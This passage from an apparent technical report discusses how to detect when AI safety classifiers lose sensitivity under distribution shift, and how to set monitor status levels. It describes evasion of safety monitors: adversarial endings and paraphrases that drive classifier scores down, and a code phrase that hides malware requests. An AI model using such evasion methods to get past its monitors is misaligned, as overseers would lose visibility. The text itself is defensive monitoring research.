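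Those four incidents served as known positives, but they are weak evidence of the search's sensitivity. They weren't a random sample of all incidents, because Anthropic knew about them before it ran the search, and even with a random sample, four catches out of four would give a lower bound of only 47%. If the first scan dropped an unfamiliar kind of incident, Claude never saw it. An operator who uses this method should therefore also have people read a random sample of what the first scan rejected.

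## Estimating the loss when no labels arrive

Planted cases and audits both depend on people to write or label messages. Several methods instead estimate a classifier's current accuracy from the huge numbers of unlabelled live messages and scores that the operator collects. They all assume something about how the traffic has changed, and the unlabelled data can't confirm that assumption.

### Three kinds of shift

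*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, defines three kinds of shift. X is the input and Y is the right answer.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example for a message classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | Long messages become more common, but a long message is as likely to be harmful as before |
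| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | The number of attacks doubles, in the same styles as before |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X) | The operator bans a kind of request that it used to allow |

Label shift leaves sensitivity unchanged, because the classifier receives the same kinds of harmful messages as before, only more or fewer of them. The other two types of shift can change sensitivity.

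Under covariate shift, the operator can correct the original test results by importance weighting, which weights each labelled test message by its kind's share of live traffic divided by that kind's share of the test set. If long messages made up 1% of the test set and make up 5% of live traffic, each long test message counts five times and each short one 0.96 times. Weighting can't correct for kinds of message that were missing from the test set. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that P(Y given X) hasn't changed.

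The earlier calculation that a file-upload feature would lower the example classifier's sensitivity from 93% to 79% was this kind of reweighting. But it used the mix of *harmful* messages, which can't be determined from unlabelled traffic.

### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which researchers still use as a point of comparison. It needs a labelled test set, unlabelled live inputs and the classifier's confidence in each answer. For a classifier with two labels, the confidence is the probability it gives to the likelier one. The method has two steps:

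1. Choose a threshold *t* so that the share of test inputs with confidence below *t* equals the classifier's error rate on the test set.
2. Estimate the live error rate as the share of live inputs with confidence below *t*.

Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 test messages wrong, and 50 messages, not necessarily the same ones, have a confidence below 0.82. If 120 of the next 1,000 live messages fall below 0.82, the estimated error rate is 12%.

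Garg and colleagues compared estimated accuracy with true accuracy on many datasets. With natural changes to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the better version of ATC was off by 0.8 percentage points on average. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, ATC was off by 7.1 points, compared with 11 for simply averaging the classifier's confidence. The largest errors, 6.6 to 18.3 points, came when a known category contained new subtypes. A new style of attack is similar because it belongs to a category the classifier knows but looks different from the training examples.

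These errors are far too large for a monitor that looks for rare problems. When the example classifier's sensitivity fell from 95% to 60%, its overall accuracy fell by 0.04 percentage points, a twentieth of ATC's error on ImageNet.

ATC also fails when the classifier is confidently wrong. Leong added machine-generated endings to harmful prompts, and for most of the prompts he checked, a DeBERTa classifier's score dropped from at least 0.95 to 0.01 or less. ATC would count such low scores as confident, correct answers, so its accuracy estimate could rise during the attack.

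*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) traces the weakness of existing methods to their taking all their evidence from the model under evaluation, and proposes adding a second, more general model. Leong's results suggest that a second model can help. Llama Guard, which the altered prompts did not target, flagged 37 of 49 that the DeBERTa classifier had scored as safe, but it missed the other 12.

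Another approach is to train a separate estimator to predict when the classifier is wrong. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) uses a safety classifier's activations to estimate how likely each answer is to conflict with the operator's policy. A change in these estimates is also a sign of shift, and the operator can then use a limited number of labels to update the estimator.

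### Why no method works for every shift

Suppose 100 of the example classifier's 100,000 daily messages start containing an unfamiliar phrase, "water the night garden". The classifier scores them all 0.02 and clears them. It still catches 95 of the 100 familiar harmful messages.

The phrase might come from a new video game and all 100 messages might be harmless, in which case sensitivity is still 95%. Or people on a forum might have agreed to use it as a code for malware. There would then be 200 harmful messages, of which the classifier catches 95, so its sensitivity would be 47.5%. The messages, scores and embeddings are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only this data must give the same estimate for both and will be wrong in at least one.

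Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, even with complete knowledge of the labelled test distribution and the live input distribution, an operator can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if a further assumption determines P(Y given X) in live traffic. Knowing that the change is either covariate shift or label shift, without knowing which, is not enough.

Suppose a classifier flagged 200 of 1,000 test messages and now flags 480 of 1,000 live messages, and the operator knows nothing else about the live ones.

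| | Testing | Live, if covariate shift | Live, if label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, harmful | 180 | 432 | 468 |
| Flagged, harmless | 20 | 48 | 12 |
| Cleared, harmful | 20 | 13 | 52 |
| Cleared, harmless | 780 | 507 | 468 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 97% | 90% |

Under covariate shift, 90% of flagged messages and 2.5% of cleared ones are harmful, as in testing. Under label shift, the classifier still flags 90% of harmful messages and 2.5% of harmless ones. Both explanations fit the 480 flags, but label shift implies four times as many missed harmful messages.

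An operator who can't choose between explanations can report a range or a worst case. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calculates a worst case for shifts in variables that a language model can't capture from the text. It defines a set of plausible live distributions and finds the model's worst performance over that set. The result depends on how much change the operator considers plausible, but that assumption is explicit.

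### Disagreement between models

D3M, a method from Nguyen and colleagues, raises an alarm when a classifier has probably become worse, but doesn't estimate its accuracy. It compares the classifier's answers with alternative answers that would fit the training data about equally well. For example, suppose the word "malware" appeared in every request for malware in the training data and in no other message. A rule that detects such requests and a rule that detects the word would agree on all the training data but disagree on a live request that describes malware without using the word. That disagreement is a sign that the training data doesn't determine the answer.

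D3M works in three steps:

1. The developer trains a neural network on labelled data. For each input, its last layer gives a probability distribution over possible scores instead of one fixed set. The average over this distribution gives the classifier's ordinary answer, and random draws from it give alternative answers.
2. The software takes a batch of familiar inputs that the network hasn't trained on and draws 5,000 sets of alternative answers. For each set, it calculates the share of inputs on which the alternative differs from the ordinary answer, and it keeps the largest share. It repeats this for 1,000 batches to learn how much disagreement is normal.
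3. In use, the software does the same for a batch of live inputs. It raises an alarm if the largest share is at or above a high percentile of the 1,000 stored values, such as the 90th for a false-alarm rate of 10%.

For example, if the 90th percentile is 12% and one set of alternatives differs on 9 of 50 live messages (18%), the alarm goes off. Only the first step needs labels.

The researchers tested D3M on three datasets in which performance was known to fall. The classifiers diagnosed heart disease at new hospitals, recognised objects in newly collected photographs, and looked for cancer in tissue slides from another hospital. These are the average detection rates:

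| Live inputs in each batch | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The detection rate was erratic on small batches. With 50 heart patients, its standard deviation between runs was 33 percentage points. Detectron, an older method, detected 82% of the heart disease batches and 83% of the photograph batches at that size, but it needs the original training data and has to train models while in use.

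D3M's advantage is that it can ignore harmless shifts. On hospital records, a model that predicted death within 14 days performed about as well on patients from later years as on earlier ones, and D3M raised few alarms. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 performed worse as the test groups included more patients over 85, and D3M detected the change.

The detection rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose D3M's settings partly for a high detection rate, and an operator can't do that for a shift that hasn't happened yet. The researchers also counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data, and repeated the training until they had ten such runs. An operator could apply the same filter before launch.

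D3M's mathematical guarantees apply to an idealised version with two labels. Its false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. Given enough live inputs, it will detect a harmful shift if the alternatives can disagree with the classifier more on live data than on familiar data. If they can't, the detection rate stays about as low as the false-alarm rate, however many inputs arrive. Such missed detections are more likely with a poorly trained classifier, because its alternatives already disagree with it on familiar data.

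The proofs also assume that the right answer for each input hasn't changed, so they don't cover concept shift. D3M can't distinguish the video game from the malware code, so it would raise an alarm in both cases or in neither.

Rare problems are an obstacle here too. A batch of 200 messages from the running example contains a harmful one only about a fifth of the time. Even when the classifier's sensitivity has fallen to 60%, an alternative that caught every harmful message and treated harmless ones identically would disagree with it on only 40 of the day's 100,000 messages. In practice, disagreements about harmless messages would determine whether the alarm went off.

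### Conformal prediction and abstention

With conformal prediction, the classifier returns a set of labels for each message. The set should contain the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If the set contains both "harmful" and "harmless", or neither, the classifier abstains, and the operator can send the message to a person.

To choose which labels go in the set, the developer needs labelled calibration messages that the classifier hasn't trained on. For each one, the developer calculates 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the right label, so a high value means a bad mistake. With 99 calibration messages and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest value.

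With a cut-off of 0.6, the set for a new message includes every label with a probability of at least 0.4. If the classifier gives "harmless" 97%, the set contains only "harmless". If it gives "harmless" 55% and "harmful" 45%, the set contains both and the classifier abstains.

Coverage is the share of messages whose set contains the right label. It will be at least 90% on average if live messages come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Like overall accuracy, though, coverage can be misleading when problems are rare. In the running example, a classifier that labelled everything harmless would have 99.9% coverage. The developer can avoid this by calculating a separate cut-off for "harmful" using only harmful messages.

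The guarantee no longer holds after a shift. Under covariate shift, importance weighting can restore it by giving more weight to the calibration messages that resemble live traffic, but only if the weights are accurate.

### How reweighting failed without an error

Leong tried this on his four safety classifiers with three of the shifts from his detection study: paraphrased harmful requests, public jailbreaks and machine-generated endings. The target coverage was 90%. For Llama Guard, paraphrasing lowered coverage from 89% to 17.5%, and reweighting recovered only 1.5 points. Reweighting worked well for just one classifier, a version of DeBERTa, raising its coverage on paraphrased requests from 39.5% to 78.5%. For the other three classifiers, the weighting stopped working on all three shifts, and the software gave no warning.

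To estimate the weights, Leong trained a logistic regression to tell calibration messages from live ones by their embeddings. A calibration message that looks more like live traffic gets a higher weight, within limits of 0.1 and 10. But Llama Guard's embeddings contain 4,096 numbers, enough for the regression to separate the few hundred messages perfectly into the two groups. It gave every calibration message almost no chance of being live, so all the weights fell to 0.1 and, being equal, had almost no effect.

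A common check would have been misleading. The effective sample size is

(Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*²,

where *w* is the weight of each message. A low value usually warns that a few messages dominate the result. With 300 equal weights it is 300, the highest possible value, which looks ideal. The operator should also check how many weights are at the limit.

The regression can separate the messages it was trained on even when nothing has changed. Leong randomly split one set of familiar prompts in two and trained the regression to tell the halves apart, using embeddings from the other DeBERTa-based classifier. It was 94% accurate on its training prompts, but its AUROC on new ones was 53%, close to chance. He didn't run this test on the two larger classifiers.

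Leong then reduced the larger classifiers' embeddings to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On the public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, both failed again. He didn't test whether reducing them to 32 numbers restores coverage on the other shifts.

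Even these gains are hard to interpret, because every calibration message was harmless and Leong labelled every message after the shift harmful. Coverage was therefore measured on harmless messages before the shift and on harmful ones after it, so some of the drop might have appeared even if the style of harmful messages hadn't changed. Importance weighting can't correct for this, since harmless examples don't show how the classifier scores harmful ones.

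Reweighting may also make the classifiers abstain more often. It can raise coverage only by raising the cut-off, which puts more labels in the sets. A classifier that always returned both labels would have 100% coverage but abstain on every message. Leong didn't measure how often the classifiers abstained.

### When the monitor changes the outcomes

Labels sometimes arrive later, as outcomes such as complaints or damage, but a working monitor prevents some of these outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) study this problem in hospitals in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. If an algorithm warns that a patient may develop septic shock, doctors are more likely to give antibiotics. If the patient then stays well, the warning may look like a false alarm.

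Most untreated patients had low predicted risk, so judging the algorithm only on them isn't a simple solution. The bias can also change over time as doctors come to trust the algorithm and treat more of the patients it flags. Simulations suggest that too much trust can delay the discovery that the algorithm has become worse.

An AI monitor that blocks messages has the same problem. Suppose an operator judges the example classifier only by reports of harm. The 95 harmful messages it blocks each day cause no harm, so all the reports concern the 5 it missed, and the operator would estimate its sensitivity as zero.

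Feng and colleagues show that a hospital can still detect a decline from untreated cases if it compares patients with the same predicted risk. For a message classifier, the operator could track what share of the unblocked messages scoring between 0.2 and 0.3 turned out to be harmful. This requires either that, among cases with the same prediction, the decision to intervene is unrelated to what would otherwise have happened, or that any bias from that decision stays constant, so that it cancels out when the operator compares two periods. At scores where the monitor blocks every message, there are no untreated cases to compare, so reviewers have to judge the text itself.

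The researchers applied their method to a calculator that estimates the risk of nausea after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the method raised an alarm for a version of the calculator that hospitals never updated, while a continually retrained version stayed accurate.

### Published numbers and warnings

A published sensitivity should come from labelled cases in the conditions it describes, such as planted cases or an audit. A language model can supply some of the labels if the operator corrects for its mistakes:

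true share of harmful messages = (share the model calls harmful − its false-alarm rate) ÷ (its sensitivity − its false-alarm rate).

Suppose a reviewing model flags 200 of 10,000 cleared messages as harmful, and it had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% in tests on labelled messages. The estimated true share of harmful messages is (0.02 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or 1.1%, which is about 112 messages instead of 200. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares this kind of correction with other estimators. In its simulations, the correction stayed unbiased when the true share differed between the labelled data and the new data. The correction works only if the reviewing model's error rates stay the same, so the operator should measure them again on labelled cases after a shift.

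An operator can publish an importance-weighted figure as a projection if it states the assumption of covariate shift and there is a good reason to believe that assumption. A product change that affects only message length might be such a reason.

ATC, disagreement between models and a rise in conformal abstentions can justify only a warning. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* points out that monitoring methods without labels can limit false alarms only by assuming that the deployed model is well calibrated, for example that 80% of the messages it rates as 80% likely to be harmful are harmful. A distribution shift can also make that assumption false.

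A bad result from one of these methods is a good reason to show a reduced-confidence status and plant more test cases. But a good result doesn't justify removing the status, because the estimate would be just as good if the new phrase were code for malware.

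## Choosing status levels and the action attached to each

A warning that a monitor may be missing problems is most useful if its recipients know what to do next. A classifier that has stopped working, one that has become weaker and one that nobody has tested on the current inputs each call for a different response. Engineers, fire officials, medical laboratories and seismologists have had to decide how many kinds of doubt about an instrument to report, and their answers suggest a set of statuses for an AI monitor.

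### Device signals in chemical plants

NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in industries such as chemicals, published a recommendation called NE 107 on how sensors and actuators should report their own condition. NE 107 has four signals besides normal. The OPC Foundation's *DeviceHealth Interface*, part of a standard for exchanging industrial data, defines them roughly as shown in the table below. The last column gives the quality that software normally attaches to the device's reading, according to the OPC Foundation's *Condensed Status restricted to NE 107*.

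| Signal | Meaning | Quality of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The device or something connected to it has malfunctioned | Bad |
| Function check | Someone is testing or reconfiguring the device, or has entered a substitute value | Bad |
| Out of specification | The device is operating outside its specified range, or its own checks suggest that its readings are off | Uncertain |
| Maintenance required | The reading is valid, but the device is nearly worn out or will soon lose some function | Good |

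A classifier that receives messages outside its operating conditions is "out of specification". "Maintenance required" would suit a classifier that still passes its tests but whose planted test cases are a year old. The maintenance team needs to know this, but users don't have to do anything differently.

Wolff (2014), in *What does the Process Automation understand under Diagnosis?*, explains why chemical plants need more than the green and red lights common in factories. Factory staff can usually switch off a machine and replace the faulty part. A chemical process may have to run for up to three years without stopping, so staff need to know which faults can wait.

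A single device can report many specific diagnoses. For example, a flowmeter might detect that its pipe is only partly full and show this as "out of specification" with a code number and a suggested remedy. The right signal can depend on the plant. Corrosion, in Wolff's example, may be a failure that requires stopping the process in one application and a maintenance request in another. He therefore wants users to be able to choose which signal each diagnosis triggers, within limits set by the manufacturer.

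The same division of work makes sense for AI monitors, because the developer knows that a classifier is weak on long messages, and the operator knows whether it is used to count spam or to block dangerous chemistry advice.

Several signals can apply at once, so the display needs an order of priority. According to NAMUR's *NE 107 has been revised*, the 2017 edition added such an order and a request that devices show status changes immediately. Endress+Hauser's *NAMUR NE 107*, a manufacturer's guide, puts failure first and function check second, even though it rates function check as low in severity. Function check probably ranks this high because a reading taken during a test is invalid, even if the reason is harmless.

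### Quality codes and missing information

In OPC's system, every reading carries a code that marks it as good, uncertain or bad. The OPC Foundation's *StatusCode assigned to a value* requires software to check this code before it uses the reading. If the server has no known value, it must send an empty value, which stops other programs from averaging a made-up number into their results. In Leong's experiments, by contrast, the software turned a classifier's empty reply into a score of 1.0.

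More detailed codes give the reason a value is uncertain. In the OPC Foundation's *Data Access status codes*, one reason is that the value combines several sources and too few of them are good. Another is that the connection has failed and the server is still showing the last good reading, which may no longer be current.

The scheme has one serious gap. A server that doesn't support status information must mark every value as good, so "good" can mean either that the server found no problem or that it can't check for one.

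*Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes a similar risk in software that looks for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Depending on how it handles missing data, the software might rate a patient as low risk because doctors haven't ordered enough tests. They might then delay the tests that would reveal the illness. The paper calls this risk theoretical but says most existing sepsis algorithms probably share it. An AI monitor should avoid both problems by starting in an "unknown" status and showing "normal" only after it has passed a test.

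### Trouble signals and fire watches

*A Guide to Fire Alarm Basics*, from the US National Fire Protection Association, distinguishes three conditions a fire alarm panel can show. An alarm means an immediate threat, such as smoke. A trouble signal means a fault in the alarm system itself, such as a broken wire. A supervisory signal means a problem in other equipment the panel monitors, such as a closed sprinkler valve.

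In a conventional fire alarm circuit, a little current flows when nothing is wrong. A detector that senses smoke shorts the circuit and raises the current, whereas a broken wire stops it, so the panel can distinguish a quiet detector from a disconnected one. Staff can silence a trouble signal, but it must sound again every 24 hours until someone fixes the fault, according to Electrical Contractor's *Fire Alarm Requirements of NFPA 72*.

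Fire rules also specify what people must do while the equipment is out of service. The Seattle Fire Department's *Fire Watch and Out of Service Fire Protection Systems* (2022) requires a fire watch, in which people patrol the affected parts of the building to look for fire, visiting each area at least every 15 minutes. The owner must also tell tenants in the affected areas how long the outage is likely to last. Too many false alarms can also lead to a required fire watch, even if the system still detects fires.

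Removing the hazard can make a watch unnecessary. Seattle normally prohibits using a cooker while its hood's fire protection is out of service, and an unused cooker doesn't need a fire watch. Similarly, an operator who stops accepting long messages no longer needs a monitor that can read them.

How long a fault can last before it requires action depends on what other protection remains. *Systems Out of Service*, the Minnesota Department of Health's guidance for health care facilities, cites a national code that requires a fire watch or an evacuation once a building's fire alarm has been out for more than four hours in any 24-hour period. The limit for sprinklers is ten hours, partly because the fire alarm usually still works. An AI operator could likewise allow more time for repairs if a second monitor covers the same messages.

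### Blood samples and earthquake catalogues

Medical laboratories use numerical limits to decide whether a damaged sample is still usable. Red blood cells often burst while someone is drawing or handling blood. They release potassium, which makes the patient's level look too high, and haemoglobin, which interferes with several tests. Uçar, Çat and colleagues (2022), in *Interferograms plotted with reference change value (RCV)*, deliberately damaged blood from ten volunteers and measured how much the results changed. For potassium, the average change was

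percentage change = 0.30 + 7.51 × *h*,

where *h* is the haemoglobin released, in grams per litre.

They then set two limits on the change. The lower limit is half of the ordinary variation within a healthy person, or about 2%. The upper limit is the reference change value, which is the smallest difference between two results that ordinary variation is unlikely to explain:

√2 × 1.96 × √(1.5² + 4.1²) = 12.1%.

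Here 1.5% is the laboratory's variation and 4.1% is the variation within a person. Beyond this limit, a doctor could mistake the damage for a real change in the patient. Solving the equation for *h* gives limits of 0.2 and 1.6 grams per litre. The laboratory can report potassium as usual when *h* is below 0.2, add a comment when it is between the two limits, and reject the result when it is above 1.6.

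For ALT, a liver enzyme, the limits are 0.8 and 5.9 grams per litre. A sample with 2 grams per litre therefore gives a usable ALT result, with a comment, but no usable potassium result. For the same reason, a status should apply to a particular use of a monitor or a particular kind of input, not to the monitor as a whole.

Verbal descriptions are a poor substitute for these limits. *A collaborative study by the Working Group on Hemostasis and Thrombosis* criticizes clotting-test guidelines for telling laboratories to reject badly damaged samples without giving a clear threshold. A status level defined only as "significantly degraded" would be just as hard to apply to a classifier.

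Correcting the result is another option, but 89% of the laboratories that check for such problems don't do it, according to the *European survey on preanalytical sample handling*. Data from Uçar and colleagues suggest one reason. At 4 grams per litre, potassium rose by 29% on average, but the standard deviation between volunteers was about 8 percentage points, so a fixed correction would often be wrong. An operator who raised every score on long messages by a fixed amount would have the same problem, because the effect of length depends on the rest of the message.

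Seismologists go further and publish the size of the smallest earthquake that a catalogue reliably records, which they call its magnitude of completeness. This threshold rises after a large earthquake because the waves from many aftershocks overlap and hide the smaller ones. Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson (2006), in *Comparison of Short-Term and Time-Independent Earthquake Forecast Models for Southern California*, estimate it as

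M_c = M − 4.5 − 0.75 × log₁₀(*t*),

where M is the magnitude of the large earthquake and *t* is the number of days since it happened. After a magnitude 7 earthquake, the threshold at 0.01 day (about 14 minutes) is 7 − 4.5 + 1.5, or 4.0. After one day the logarithm is zero and the threshold is 2.5.

Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so those of at least magnitude 2.5 are about 32 times (10^1.5) as common as those of at least magnitude 4.0. Fourteen minutes after the main shock, only about 3% of aftershocks of at least magnitude 2.5 are large enough for the catalogue to record reliably. Someone who ignored this might conclude that small aftershocks became more common during the day, when in fact the catalogue had become better at recording them.

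No similar formula predicts how a classifier will recover, so its operator has to measure sensitivity again. The status can still show what the monitor can detect, for example that it catches 95% of harmful short English messages and 60% of long ones. It should also show when reviewers are overloaded. If reviewers can read 1,100 alarms a day and 5,000 arrive, they may read only the highest-scoring ones and miss real problems that the classifier flagged.

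### Four statuses for an AI monitor

Four statuses are enough for the classifier in the running example, which has a minimum acceptable sensitivity of 80%.

| Status | When to show it | Default action |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Current tests give a lower bound on sensitivity at or above the minimum | Use the monitor as usual |
| Reduced | The monitor returns valid scores, but current tests give a lower bound below the minimum | Add a second monitor or human review, or narrow the service |
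| Unavailable | The monitor returns no valid scores, or someone is updating it | Switch to another monitor, or hold or refuse the affected messages |
| Unknown | No current test covers these inputs | Plant test cases immediately, and act as for "reduced" until the results arrive |

The statuses "reduced", "unavailable" and "unknown" all signal lower confidence, but each calls for a different action from the operator. The status should change to "unknown" when a distribution-shift detector raises an alarm, when the input is in an untested language, or when the watched model is updated to a new version. Results from planted test cases can then be used to change the status to "normal" or "reduced".

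The operator could split "reduced" into mild and severe, but only if the two would lead to different actions. Otherwise the lower bound gives the same information more precisely. When more than one status applies to the same messages, the display should show the one with the strictest action and list the other causes below it.

If the operator relies on two monitors together, their status should depend on what they catch as a pair. Losing one may leave the pair below the minimum even though the other works as well as before. OPC has a similar code for a value with too few good sources.

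### Choosing a fallback

Suppose again that the file-upload feature has launched, bringing 5,000 long messages a day. The classifier misses 40% of the 44 harmful ones, or about 18. It works normally on short English messages, so the operator needs a fallback only for the long ones.

A second monitor is the least disruptive option. If it catches half of the harmful messages that the classifier misses, the pair catches 60% + 40% × 0.5, or 80%, which just meets the minimum but leaves no margin for chance in the test. If it catches 90% of them, the pair catches 96%. The team has to measure this share by sending the same planted cases through both monitors. The team also needs to reserve enough computing capacity beforehand.

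Human review works for small numbers of messages. The classifier clears about 4,950 long messages a day, and even at ten minutes each, reading them would take 825 hours, or more than 100 eight-hour shifts. Review is more practical for a rare topic or for an AI agent's few irreversible actions.

The operator can also refuse messages over 10,000 tokens, where the classifier is weak, but attackers may respond by splitting a long request into several short messages. Kramár and colleagues' probes missed more than a quarter of attacks spread over several messages, so the operator should test the classifier on split requests before relying on a length limit.

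Stopping the whole service is a last resort for when the operator can't tell which messages are affected, or when even a few misses would be unacceptable.

### Stopping or continuing with a warning

A rough calculation can help the operator decide whether to stop accepting long messages. Stopping would prevent about 17.6 misses a day but would mean refusing about 4,940 harmless messages that the classifier would have cleared, or about 280 for each miss prevented. It is therefore worthwhile if one missed message does more than about 280 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one.

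With a second monitor that catches 90% of the classifier's misses, about 1.8 harmful long messages would get through each day, and the ratio would be about 2,800 to one. An operator who can't measure the harm exactly may still be able to tell whether it exceeds the ratio. A missed spam message is clearly not 280 times as bad as a refused document, but detailed help with a chemical weapon could easily be more than 2,800 times as bad.

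This calculation is about stopping the service. Switching off the monitor while the service continues is a different decision, which the University of Michigan faced with a model from Epic that warned hospital staff about possible sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the university paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient was hospitalized, because nurses said there were too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) presents the case as an example of distribution shift, since the pandemic had changed the hospital's patient population.

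The cause is less certain than some later accounts suggest. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* says staff had to deactivate a widely used sepsis system because it couldn't adapt to the new patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts* says only that distribution shift could explain the alerts, and adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched. More than a quarter of patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been for people who were very ill.

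Withdrawing the sepsis model was a reasonable response to too many alerts, particularly since sepsis warning systems had not reliably improved patients' outcomes, and doctors and nurses could still look for sepsis themselves. Withdrawing a monitor because it has lost sensitivity would be a poor response. If the example classifier's overall sensitivity fell to 60%, switching it off would reduce the harmful messages it catches from 60 a day to none. The operator should keep it running, continue to review its alarms and stop treating cleared messages as safe. Lost sensitivity is also harder to notice. The nurses noticed the sepsis model's problem because it produced more alerts, and they would have had much less to report if it had started to miss patients instead.

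Withholding a doubtful result can also do harm. *Challenges of providing biochemistry results in a patient with Evans syndrome* (Rico Ríos, Bransfield and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman whose immune system was destroying her red blood cells. When cells burst during a blood draw, the laboratory can ask for a new sample. Hers were bursting inside her body, so each new sample had the same problem, and the laboratory's software kept blocking the results. By her fifth day in hospital, two measures of kidney function had reached about five times their earlier levels. Her doctors began to suspect kidney failure on the sixth day but couldn't see those results.

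On the ninth day, the laboratory introduced an intermediate category. It released results below the manufacturer's damage limit as usual. It reported results between that limit and a higher one from published research as a "guide value", with advice to interpret it cautiously. It withheld results above the higher limit and told the doctors to contact a consultant. The share of results it withheld fell from 51% to 13%, while the share reported as guide values rose from 3% to 25%.

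Rico Ríos and colleagues say that the new results helped doctors decide when to start and stop the patient's kidney treatment. She later died of several complications, and a single case can't show whether earlier results would have changed the outcome. The amount of damage in her blood also varied during her stay, so the new rule may not explain all of the drop in withheld results.

Withholding a score therefore makes most sense when a better measurement will soon be available. An operator who can send a message to a working second monitor should wait for that monitor's score. Without a second monitor, a score with a clear warning is usually better than no score, provided that the harm from a miss is low enough for the service to continue. But people may ignore a warning, so the operator should build the fallback into the software wherever possible.

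### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving a status

A monitor near its minimum sensitivity may pass one test and fail the next, so returning to normal should require stronger evidence than staying there. The example classifier enters "reduced" if it catches fewer than 54 of 60 planted cases, because the lower bound on its sensitivity is then below 80%. The operator could require at least 56 catches to return it to normal, which corresponds to a lower bound of about 85%.

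The higher requirement matters most when a team keeps testing after an inadequate repair. Suppose the repair leaves the classifier's true sensitivity at 78%. If passing requires catching at least 54 in a batch of 60, the classifier has a 1.3% chance of passing on any one batch, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in 20 batches. Raising the requirement to 56 reduces the 23% to about 3%.

This protection has a drawback. If the true sensitivity is 90% and the team runs a separate batch every six hours, a single threshold of 54 would change the status about 1.9 times a day. Requiring 56 to leave "reduced" lowers this to about 1.3 times a day, but the classifier then shows "reduced" about 59% of the time instead of 39%. Larger batches are a better solution, because a classifier this good would rarely fail them.

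The return test should use only new cases, planted after the repair, and should include the kind of message that the classifier was missing. Under a similar Seattle Fire Department rule, a fire protection system returns to service only after a certified technician has tested it and confirmed that it works. The technician then replaces its red tag with a white one.

Short recoveries shouldn't reset the deadline for stronger action either. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, counts all sprinkler outages within 24 hours towards a ten-hour limit in its guidance *Notification/Fire Watch*. A hospital whose sprinklers are off for eight hours, and then for another three later that evening, has passed the limit. An AI operator could similarly add up the time a monitor spends in "reduced" and narrow the service when the total reaches a set limit.

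### Expiry times and stale "normal" signals

A "normal" status can remain on a dashboard long after the software behind it has crashed. Each status therefore needs an expiry time, and the software that reads the status has to enforce it. OPC's codes similarly don't mark old values as stale, so the software that receives a value has to check its timestamp.

Each status record should give both the time of publication and the period in which the team collected the evidence. In OPC's system, when a connection fails, the server's timestamp shows when the server last checked the connection, and no longer shows when it last confirmed the value. An AI status could go wrong in the same way if a program kept publishing "normal" every minute based on tests from the previous week. If either the publication or the evidence is too old, the status should change to unknown.

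The operator can calculate the expiry time from the permitted time to alert, which is just under seven hours in the running example. The latest 60 planted cases cover six of those hours. If the publishing program crashed just before it was due to report the loss, users would see "normal" until the last record expired. An expiry time of 30 minutes would bring the total to six and a half hours, which is within the limit, but one hour would slightly exceed it.

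When a "reduced" status expires, it should also change to "unknown", never to "normal", so that the fallback stays in place until somebody has evidence that the monitor has recovered.

### A complete status record

Suppose the operator has been screening long messages with both the classifier and a second monitor. Together they catch 57 of 60 planted long messages, for a lower bound of 87.6%, and the status is normal. The second monitor then starts returning empty replies, and three minutes later the software publishes this record:

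| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Reduced |
| Scope | Messages over 10,000 tokens; no change for shorter messages |
| Start time | 6 October 2026, 14:02 UTC, when the second monitor last returned a valid score |
| Published | 14:05 UTC |
| Cause | The second monitor is returning empty replies; the team doesn't yet know why |
| Lower bound on sensitivity | 48.5% for the classifier alone; the minimum is 80% |
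| Evidence | The classifier caught 36 of 60 long messages planted between 08:00 and 14:00 UTC |
| Action | Refuse new messages over 10,000 tokens; screen again the long messages cleared since 14:02 |
| Return to normal | Both monitors return valid scores and together catch at least 56 of 60 newly planted long messages |
| Next update | By 14:35 UTC; if none arrives, the status becomes unknown and the length limit stays in place |

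The status is "reduced" because the classifier still returns valid scores for long messages. The second monitor's own status is "unavailable", which the team repairing it would see in a separate record. The operator can calculate the new lower bound without rerunning the tests because the test software recorded which monitor caught each planted case.

The operator needs the start time to know which messages to check again. About ten long messages arrived between 14:02 and 14:05, and only the classifier screened them. If the record included only the time of publication, the operator wouldn't know to recheck them.

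## Warning people in time, and whether they respond

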